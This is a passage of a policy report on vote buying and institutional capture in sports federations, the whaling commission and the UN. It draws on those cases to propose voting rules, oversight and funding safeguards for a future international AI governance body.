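Becht and Enriques think the open vote would help reformers. An association that supported the president for the sake of its grants would have to do so in front of its own public, and some might decide that the money wasn't worth the embarrassment. But an open vote could also protect the president. If he survived, he would know which associations had voted against him, and FIFA's administration would still be approving their projects. For a small association that depends on its grant, the risk of retaliation probably outweighs the embarrassment. Rivals to Infantino have since entered the March 2027 election, in which such an association can vote against him without his finding out.

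At the International Whaling Commission, Japan, which was accused of buying votes, repeatedly proposed secret ballots. Members voted the idea down, including at the start of the 2006 meeting in St Kitts and Nevis. Japan and its supporters argued that small countries feared reprisals, such as tourism boycotts by conservation groups. Opponents replied that governments should answer publicly for their votes.

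A buyer would presumably want to check the votes it paid for, but Japan may have trusted the countries it had recruited and thought that secret ballots would free others from Western pressure. If so, Japan expected to gain more from weakening its opponents' threats than it would lose by being unable to see how the countries it aided had voted. A secret ballot would also have hidden the votes that Dippel later matched with Japanese aid.

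Research on national elections finds that secrecy often fails to stop vote buying. Ascencio and Chang review several reasons in *Does vote buying undermine confidence in ballot secrecy?* Brokers can target people who already lean toward their candidate or feel obliged to return a favor. They can pay opponents to stay at home, since anyone can see who turned up. They can also pay according to the published result for a small area.

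Ascencio and Chang add another explanation, that a bribe can itself make voters doubt that the ballot is secret. Voters don't know whether a candidate can find out how they voted. If only candidates who could find out offered bribes, an offer would be a sign that this one could. In a survey experiment, 1,043 people in Mexico imagined an election in which a broker for the candidate they opposed either did or did not offer them goods. They then rated how likely the broker was to discover their vote if he wanted to. The share who thought it not likely at all was 34 percent with an offer and 40.5 percent without one, while the share who thought it very likely was 16.3 percent with an offer and 11.8 percent without one.

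The difference is modest and comes from an imagined situation, but a laboratory experiment with real decisions gave a similar result. Participants who received a bribe were more likely to doubt that the ballot was secret and more likely to vote for the candidate who had paid them.

The participants were ordinary citizens, not diplomats or sports officials. International bodies may be more vulnerable because they have so few voters. Suppose a candidate pays 26 of 38 delegates and then receives only 20 votes. The candidate knows that at least six of them cheated, but not which ones. A careful buyer would promise to pay all 26 only if the total reached 26, which would give each of them a reason to keep the bargain and press the others to do the same. The body could hide the total by announcing only the winner, but then nobody outside could check the count.

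Phone cameras defeat secrecy more directly, as the weightlifting elections showed. Organizers can collect phones at the door. They could also let any delegate exchange a marked ballot for a new one without giving a reason, so a photograph would prove very little.

Secrecy also keeps a foreign ministry from checking how its own ambassador voted. The institution could record each vote in a sealed file that only the voter's own government could open. A broker could still ask a corrupt minister to open the file, but would then have to involve another person.

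### Matching the rule to the decision

Most organizations already use different voting rules for different decisions. The table shows a reasonable combination for an AI body with equal votes. It is based mainly on the cases and models in this section, because nobody has tested the rules side by side.

| Decision | Majority | Ballot | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electing or dismissing a leader | Simple | Secret | Delegates can sell votes without their governments knowing |
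| Binding rules and technical standards | Two thirds of all members | Open | A third of members can block |
| Budget and large grants | A majority of funders and a majority of recipients | Open | Donors may settle the main questions beforehand |
| Agendas and procedure | Simple, of those voting | Open | Votes are cheap, though little depends on them |

Votes to elect or dismiss leaders should be secret, because leaders control posts and money and can reward or punish members for years. A simple majority is enough, since a higher threshold for dismissal would mainly protect whoever was already in office. Votes on binding rules should be open, because citizens have to live with the rules and should know whether their government agreed to them. Consensus is still worth seeking before either kind of vote, but a single member should not be able to stop a meeting by refusing to approve its agenda,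 as the United States did at the WTO.

Appointments to a scientific panel are harder to fit into such a scheme. The General Assembly voted on the whole list of 40 scientists at once, so governments could not reject a single name. Electing each scientist separately would let them do so, but it would invite the campaigns and vote swaps that surround Security Council seats. As a compromise, the Assembly could vote on the whole list but let a fixed share of members, perhaps a tenth, demand a separate secret ballot on any single name. Ukraine could then have challenged Russia's nominee without voting against the other 39, if enough other governments had joined it.

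Members will find it easiest to agree on such rules before they know who will gain from them. Changing them later can be very difficult. The WTO needs every member's acceptance to alter its consensus rule, and GEF's council can amend its procedures only by consensus. If WAICO's first council lets the chairperson decide when the search for consensus has failed, a buyer who wants a vote to go ahead may need to persuade only the chairperson.

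## Oversight, money rules and outside enforcement

A voting rule can make a majority more expensive to buy, but it can't uncover bribes or punish people for taking them. Sports bodies have tried to add those powers since 1999, usually after a scandal. Some of their reforms are still in force a quarter of a century later, but FIFA undid much of its own package within eight years.

### The Olympic committee after Salt Lake City

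The International Olympic Committee (IOC) is a private body of about a hundred members, who each have one vote and elect new members themselves. In late 1998 a Utah television station reported that Salt Lake City's bid committee had been paying college costs for a member's daughter. Investigators then found that the bid committee had spent more than $1 million on members and their relatives, in cash, scholarships, medical care and gifts. The IOC expelled six members, and four resigned.

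In December 1999, under pressure from its sponsors and the US Congress, the IOC adopted 50 reforms. They barred members from visiting cities bidding for the Games, created an ethics commission and limited presidents to 12 years in office. In 2023 several members urged President Thomas Bach to change the term limit and stay on, but he left on schedule in 2025.

Rio de Janeiro's former governor, Sérgio Cabral, told a court in 2019 that he had paid about $2 million for votes when the IOC awarded the city the 2016 Games in 2009. If he told the truth, vote buying continued ten years after the reforms. A ban on visits does not stop payments through a middleman. Since 2019 the IOC's board has normally negotiated with one preferred host and then asked the members to approve it, as they did with Brisbane in 2021 by 72 votes to 5. This makes bribing ordinary members nearly pointless, but it makes the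 few people who choose the preferred host more valuable targets.

### FIFA's reforms and their reversal

FIFA's members adopted their reforms in February 2016, nine months after the Zurich arrests and hours before they elected Infantino. The vote was 179 to 22, according to SBS. (FairSquare's *Joint statement on FIFA misgovernance* (2025) gives 176 in favor, but 179 and 22 add up to the 201 votes cast.) A larger council with at least one woman from each confederation replaced the executive committee. The president and council members were limited to three four-year terms, FIFA would publish senior officials' pay every year, and candidates would face independent integrity checks, according to theScore's *FIFA votes to back reform package at extraordinary congress* (2016).

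FIFA's independent oversight weakened first, when the members voted 186 to 1 in May 2016 to let the council appoint and dismiss people on the ethics and audit committees. Domenico Scala, who chaired the audit committee and had led the reform work, resigned the next day because he thought the committees had lost their independence (SBS's *FIFA reformer Scala quits over loss of independence*). FIFA (2016) replied that Scala had misread the decision and that the council needed the power to fill vacancies until the next congress and to remove members who breached their duties.

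Later events favor Scala's reading. In 2017 both chairmen of the ethics committee lost their posts, which they called the "de facto end to the reform efforts". Miguel Maduro, chairman of a new governance committee, had blocked Russia's deputy prime minister from joining the council because a serving politician did not meet the neutrality rules. Maduro soon lost his post too, and three colleagues resigned in protest, according to Action News Jax's *The 'legal bribery' and duality of Gianni Infantino's FIFA*.

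The reversals became formal in 2024, when the members raised the number of standing committees, which the reformers had cut, from seven to 35. Dunbar (2024), in *FIFA is quietly unwinding nearly all the reforms it agreed to*, points out that this gave Infantino hundreds of expenses-paid posts to offer the officials who vote in presidential elections. FIFA argued that more committees would mean more seats for women. Women in Football welcomed one of the new committees but doubted that the extra seats would necessarily go to women (*74th FIFA Congress*, 2024). FIFA also decided not to count Infantino's first three years toward the term limit, so he could serve 15 years instead of 12. The Asian confederation planned to abolish its own term limits the same week.

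Some of the 2016 reforms survive. FIFA still publishes its president's pay, so critics can see that it has more than doubled. It audits every association each year but keeps the audits private. In 2025 it was restricting or suspending funds to 14 associations. Its ethics judges still punish people, though sometimes slowly. In September 2026 they banned Vincent Cassell, the longtime head of football in Montserrat, for life over financial misconduct. FIFA had already sanctioned him in 2011 over the Caribbean envelopes, but he had kept his post, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *FIFA veta de por vida a 2 dirigentes por irregularidades financieras* (2026). Montserrat, which has about 4,400 people, received $8.9 million from FIFA between 2016 and 2022.

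FIFA weakened rules that would have constrained its president, and the rules that survive mostly constrain national officials. The members agreed to these changes. Amending FIFA's statutes takes a three-quarters majority, but that threshold did not protect against a president whom almost everyone was willing to support. FairSquare blames the grants, which it says give associations a reason to stay loyal. Maduro thinks more officials would like reform than outsiders suppose, but that they fear losing access and posts. He concludes that reform has to come from outside.

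FIFA's council set up a governance working group in October 2026, after the failed sale of a stake in the World Cup. *Infantino apology fails to quell FIFA leadership challenge* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that Bernd Neuendorf, the president of the German association, wants reform but considers it impossible under Infantino.

### A separate integrity unit in athletics

World Athletics had a scandal as serious as FIFA's. Its president until 2015, Lamine Diack of Senegal, took money to help Russian athletes hide positive doping tests, and a French court convicted him of corruption in 2020. In December 2016 the members voted 182 to 10 for a new constitution that limited presidents to three four-year terms and required independent vetting of senior officials.

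It also created the Athletics Integrity Unit, which began work in April 2017. The unit has its own board and staff, investigates doping and corruption, and brings cases to a separate tribunal. A president can no longer hide a positive test, as Diack did, or threaten a member with one, as Aján allegedly did in weightlifting. Few sports bodies have acted against the leaders of a member as powerful as Russia, but in 2019 the unit charged senior officials of the Russian federation, including its president, with obstructing a doping investigation.

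The unit has lasted nearly ten years, but it has never had to charge a sitting president of World Athletics. The first real test of the term limit will come in 2027, when Sebastian Coe, who led the reforms, finishes his third term. An independent panel will oversee the 2027 election, according to World Athletics (2026). Swimming has copied the model, and its integrity unit has operated since January 2023.

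### Weightlifting, boxing and the threat of losing the Olympics

Weightlifting's members did not reform their federation until the IOC threatened the sport's place in the Games. The IOC could have acted much earlier. Play the Game's *When the silence of sport was broken* reports that critics inside the federation had complained to the IOC about millions of dollars missing from Swiss accounts, and that the IOC dismissed the matter as the federation's own business. The Court of Arbitration for Sport agreed that the IOC was free to do so.

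After the 2020 inquiry, the IOC cut the number of Olympic weightlifters from 260 in 2016 to 120 in 2024, and in December 2021 it left the sport off the initial program for the 2028 Games. The federation adopted a new constitution, gave its drug testing to an independent agency and elected new leaders in 2022. The IOC restored weightlifting to the 2028 program in October 2023.

The same threat failed in boxing. The IOC suspended the international federation in 2019 over its finances, governance and refereeing. In 2020 the federation's members elected a Russian president, Umar Kremlev, who brought in the Russian state gas company Gazprom as a sponsor. When he stood again in 2022, officials barred his only challenger the day before the vote. The Court of Arbitration for Sport ruled that the challenger had been eligible, but the members voted 106 to 36 against holding a new election. The IOC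 withdrew its recognition of the federation in June 2023.

Weightlifting had no source of money or prestige that could replace the Olympics. Boxing's leaders had money from Gazprom, which probably made the IOC's threat easier to ignore. Stone's argument about outside options seems to apply to federations as well as states. National boxing federations then left for a rival, World Boxing, which several of them had founded in 2023. The IOC recognized it provisionally in 2025 and kept boxing in the 2028 Games.

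An outside body with something valuable to withhold can therefore force reform or help members set up a new organization. AI institutions have no obvious equivalent of the IOC. A large donor could threaten to stop paying, but that donor might itself be capturing the institution.

### What governance scores miss

The most regular measure of these reforms comes from ASOIF, the association of summer Olympic federations. Every two years or so, it scores federations on 60 questions, each worth up to four points. Each federation answers the questions about itself, and a consultancy checks the answers for consistency (Hawkins, 2026, *I Trust Sport provides support for sixth ASOIF governance review*).

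World Athletics came first in the review published in June 2026, with 228 points out of 240. It had scored 113 out of 200 in the first review, in 2016–17. Weightlifting gained 21 points on the previous review, about twice the average improvement, but stayed in group B, the third tier (IWF, 2026). World Boxing came last with 117, then reached 152 in a new assessment that September, according to the Olympic Council of Asia's *World Boxing ahead on points in latest governance assessment* (2026).

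These results fit the federations' histories fairly well, except for FIFA's. FIFA scored 218, its highest ever (FIFA (2026)), about six weeks before Infantino's failed plan to sell a stake in the World Cup. Weightlifting's early score was also misleading. In 2017, the year brokers handed out $5,000 payments in a Bangkok hotel, the weightlifting federation reported that it had ranked in the top half and done very well on transparency (IWF's *ASOIF IF Good Governance study* (2017)). A later review put it in the bottom tier, but by then it was already facing criticism.

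Play the Game, a Danish organization that monitors sports politics, runs a separate benchmark with harsher results. Only three of the 11 federations it studied in 2018 and 2019 scored at least 50%. Its director, Jens Sejer Andersen, acknowledges in *Progress in sports governance is measurable, but slow* that the benchmark measures rules on paper, not how federations behave.

The scores are still useful for checking whether a rule exists. For example, 15 of 31 federations now require candidates to disclose campaign finances, up from seven two years earlier. Such a rule would have given Aján's opponents grounds for a complaint, although a broker handing out cash would not have disclosed it.

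### Why the 2015 prosecutions worked

Beginning with the Zurich arrests of May 2015, American prosecutors charged more than 50 people and companies from more than 20 countries, including people whom football's governing bodies had never punished. More than 30 pleaded guilty, juries convicted three people and one company, and victims received at least $201 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *World Cup Bribery Convictions at Risk as US Wins Dismissals* (2026).

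The main American bribery statute covers public officials, so the prosecutors relied on wire fraud, which covers dishonest schemes that use electronic payments or messages. One version of the offense applies when someone takes a bribe, depriving an employer of "honest services". The victims in this case were the football organizations that employed the officials. Much of the money passed through American banks, which gave the United States jurisdiction over bribes that foreigners paid to other foreigners. Racketeering charges let prosecutors present some 24 years of separate deals as one conspiracy.

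The prosecutors also had help from insiders. Chuck Blazer, an American who had sat on FIFA's executive committee and had not paid his taxes for years, pleaded guilty in secret in 2013 and recorded conversations with his colleagues. Defendants who faced long sentences had good reason to talk. Switzerland was also willing to arrest and extradite officials of a private association.

Most of the bribes were for television and marketing contracts, and the evidence about World Cup votes emerged in the course of that case. An earlier American case that was directly about votes failed when a judge acquitted two leaders of Salt Lake City's Olympic bid in 2003.

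The football convictions have proved less secure than they looked. In December 2025 the Justice Department told the Supreme Court it wanted to drop the case against two defendants convicted in 2023, a former Fox executive and an Argentine marketing company, although an appeals court had upheld both convictions. In *United States v. Hernan Lopez and Full Play Group* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026), the government admitted no legal error but declined to spend more resources on the two. A judge dismissed the charges in May 2026 and is considering requests from four others. The government maintains that the other final convictions stand, and in August 2026 two more Argentine businessmen admitted paying bribes in a deal that spared them a trial (CR Hoy, *Dos empresarios argentinos admiten corrupción en FIFA y evitan juicio*, 2026).

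FIFA had given President Trump its first "peace prize" days before the Justice Department's announcement. There is no evidence that the prize affected the decision, which also fits a wider American retreat from corruption cases. But enforcement by one country lasts only as long as its government wants it to, and people who fear enforcement can seek that government's favor.

### Why prosecutors can't do the same at the UN

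Government delegates have legal protection that football officials lack. Under the UN's 1946 convention on privileges and immunities, which most member states have joined, other countries may not arrest a delegate or bring a case over the delegate's official acts. Ambassadors posted to the UN in New York usually also have full diplomatic immunity. These protections are meant to stop a host government from using its police to influence votes, which would be a serious danger for any AI body based in the United States or China.

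Immunity belongs to the state rather than the delegate, so a government can waive it. It also doesn't protect delegates in their own country's courts. A government could therefore prosecute a delegate at home for secretly taking cash, but it would not want to if it had sold the vote itself.

Prosecutors can sometimes convict the person who pays a bribe. In 2015 the United States charged Ng Lap Seng, a property developer from Macau, with bribing UN diplomats to support a conference center he wanted to build. One was John Ashe of Antigua and Barbuda, a former president of the General Assembly. Ng went to prison. Prosecutors charged Ashe only with tax offenses, probably because of his immunity, and he died before trial. A company that bribed delegates to an AI body would therefore be taking a real risk, at least if the payments involved a country willing to prosecute.

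These measures do not cover aid given in exchange for votes. No general rule of international law forbids such exchanges, and American law has even encouraged them. Prosecuting one would mean charging two governments for conducting foreign policy.

Unlike delegates to other AI bodies today, those to the ISO and IEC subcommittee generally have no diplomatic immunity. ISO is a private association under Swiss law, as FIFA is, and many of the national committees are private too. Since 2016, Swiss prosecutors have been able to pursue private bribery without waiting for a complaint. Someone who paid a committee member cash for a vote on an AI standard could face charges much like those in football. Paying business partners' membership fees, as some suspected happened in Sweden in 2007, would be harder to prosecute.

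### Grants, dues and donors

The law doesn't stop a government from selling its vote, so an institution has to rely more on limiting the money its own leaders and donors control.

#### Grants by formula

FIFA's equal grants are only partly set by a fixed formula. Of the $8 million available to each association from 2023 to 2026, $3 million was for projects that FIFA's staff or development committee had to approve, and $2.4 million depended on conditions such as running competitions for both men and women. About a third had neither requirement. Between 2016 and 2022, each association received at least 55 percent of its entitlement, but most received less than the full amount. The conditions are reasonable, because FIFA should not pay for pitches that are never built, but they give its staff discretion that could hide favoritism.

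A complete formula would remove that discretion, but a president who proposed larger payments shortly before an election would still have an advantage. Hanzab (2026), in *FIFA’s Democracy Needs a Firewall Between Money and Votes*, suggests stricter rules for the year before a vote. An independent body would approve any exceptional grant, payments would follow a published schedule, and candidates could not promise money to particular associations. These rules would apparently still allow a promise to all associations, like the one Infantino made in 2016.

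Hanzab also wants FIFA to publish how much of each association's regular income comes from FIFA grants. Associations above some threshold would have to abstain on decisions that increased their own funding, as company directors do when they have a personal stake. Infantino told the members in 2024 that 70 percent of them would have no football without FIFA's money. If those associations had to abstain, about 63 of the 211 would decide the grants, most of them rich. Hanzab would reject any reform that handed control to wealthy countries, but it is hard to see how the abstention rule would avoid that. Publishing the figures therefore seems the better of the two ideas.

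#### Essential costs

A member that relies on a donor to attend meetings is easier to influence. The UN pays the travel of up to five delegates from each of the least developed countries to the Assembly's regular session, regardless of how they vote. Vote buyers reportedly covered travel in whaling and weightlifting. An AI body could cover travel and a basic technical adviser for poor members from its regular budget. This would cost little and remove an easy excuse for gifts, but a member could still accept a larger gift for something else.

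The institution's own essential costs need the same protection. Curl argues that an AI organization should be able to do its core work even if every voluntary contribution disappeared, because it will probably have to make decisions that upset the United States or China. He would accept voluntary money for less central work, such as one-off reports. This may be a mistake for a body that assesses AI risks, since choosing which reports to pay for gives donors an effective way to steer it.

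Curl also suggests charging companies for audits. If each of about 45 developers of large models paid $200,000 a year, the total would be $9 million, more than his lowest cost estimate for a scientific body. A fee fixed by law gives a company less influence than a gift, but only if the company can't choose a friendlier auditor.

#### Dues and the right to vote

Article 19 of the UN Charter takes away a member's vote in the General Assembly if it owes at least as much as its dues for the previous two full years. The Assembly can make an exception when a member can't pay because of circumstances beyond its control. The Secretary-General reports publicly on who has fallen behind and who has paid. By contrast, Tamás Aján, as president of the International Weightlifting Federation, could decide privately whose arrears to overlook.

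The UN rule that takes away a member's vote when it falls too far behind on its dues works on governments that want to keep their vote, including powerful ones. The United States paid enough of its arrears in late 1999 to avoid losing its vote the next year. But in 1964, when the Soviet Union and France refused to pay for peacekeeping missions they opposed, other members avoided enforcing the rule. The General Assembly got through almost the whole session without voting, and in 1965 the United States stopped trying to have the rule enforced.

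The minimum contribution to the UN's regular budget is 0.001 percent, or about $35,000 a year, so a donor could restore some small states' lapsed votes at little cost. The whaling commission's rule that dues must come from a government account stops donors from paying them directly. A stronger rule would require members to declare any outside money they received for their dues, though a government that wanted to hide the gift could call it budget support.

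Members also need a way to pay late without being shut out. CERN, the European physics laboratory, temporarily suspended Greece's dues in 2011, when the country could not afford them during its debt crisis. Curl recommends combining this flexibility with penalties for members that refuse to agree on a payment plan. The terms should be public and identical for members in the same position. Otherwise, a secretariat could use payment plans to do favors, as Aján did with deadlines.

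#### Limits on company and earmarked money

Curl cites three rules that legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas has proposed for earmarked contributions. Each project would need a minimum number of donors, no donor could pay more than a fixed share, and the organization would decide in advance which conditions it accepts. It might accept money for vaccines, but not money restricted to vaccines made in the donor's country. For WAICO, a comparable condition would require training to use only the donor's AI models.

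A 10 percent cap on a $5 million budget would limit each donor to $500,000. The cap would have to count a company, its subsidiaries and its home government as one donor, or they could split a large gift into several small ones. Donors can also get around such limits. Companies, for example, can give to the WHO's foundation instead of the WHO.

The main objection to capping donations is that nobody may replace the money the organization turns down. Members of the WHO have taken years to raise their dues and still pay late. An AI body would do better to set the cap before it comes to depend on any donor, and to publish every gift, its conditions and the staff posts it pays for.

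#### Published records

Almost everything researchers know about aid and votes comes from two public records, donors' aid figures and voting lists. Governments don't publish figures by recipient for most of what an AI power could offer, such as chip licenses and model access. A public register of these benefits would let journalists compare their dates with the dates of votes, though it would not make vote buying illegal. A state that used such benefits to win votes would have every reason to stay out of the register, so members would probably have to start by listing what the organization itself hands out.

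### Which safeguards have lasted

In the table, "lasting" means the safeguard is still in force where members adopted it, whether or not it works. "Reversed" means leaders, members or governments later removed or seriously weakened it. "Untested" means no body discussed here has used it long enough to judge.

| Safeguard | Rating | Route of capture it closes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters majority for binding rules | Lasting | Packing a body to pass a new rule | It kept the whaling moratorium in force, but also blocked a sanctuary |
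| Existing members approve new ones | Lasting | Membership packing | UN admission rules |
| Waiting period before new members vote | Untested | Packing just before a vote | The 2006 whaling and 2007 document format votes suggest it would help |
| Double majority of donors and recipients | Lasting | Buying poor members' votes, or control by donors | The Global Environment Facility adopted it in 1994 but had never voted by 2009 |
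| Term limits, Olympic committee | Lasting | Patronage by a long-serving leader | Bach left on schedule in 2025 |
| Term limits, FIFA | Reversed | The same | Infantino's first three years do not count |
| Separate integrity unit | Lasting | Leaders hiding or threatening doping cases | Athletics since 2017, though never against a sitting president |
| Overseers whom the council can dismiss | Reversed | Leaders' misuse of money and rules | FIFA in 2016 and 2017 |
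| Few committee posts | Reversed | Patronage through posts | FIFA went from seven committees to 35 |
| Threat to withdraw outside recognition | Lasting | Capture by a leader | Weightlifting reformed, but the old boxing federation did not |
| Criminal prosecution of private officials | Reversed in part | Cash for delegates | More than 30 guilty pleas in football, then two dismissals in 2026 |
| Equal grants by formula | Lasting | Larger grants for loyal members | FIFA since 2016, with project approval still discretionary |
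| Limits on grants and promises before an election | Untested | An incumbent's spending | Hanzab's proposal |
| Dues only from a government account | Lasting | Outsiders paying for a vote directly | The whaling commission since 2011, with unknown effect |
| Loss of vote for arrears | Lasting | Leaders choosing privately who may vote | Article 19, which members did not enforce in 1964 |
| Caps on any one donor | Untested | Steering an organization through its budget | Daugirdas's proposal, as Curl reports it |
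| Public register of benefits to members | Untested | Aid, chips or training in return for votes | Public aid records made the existing research possible |
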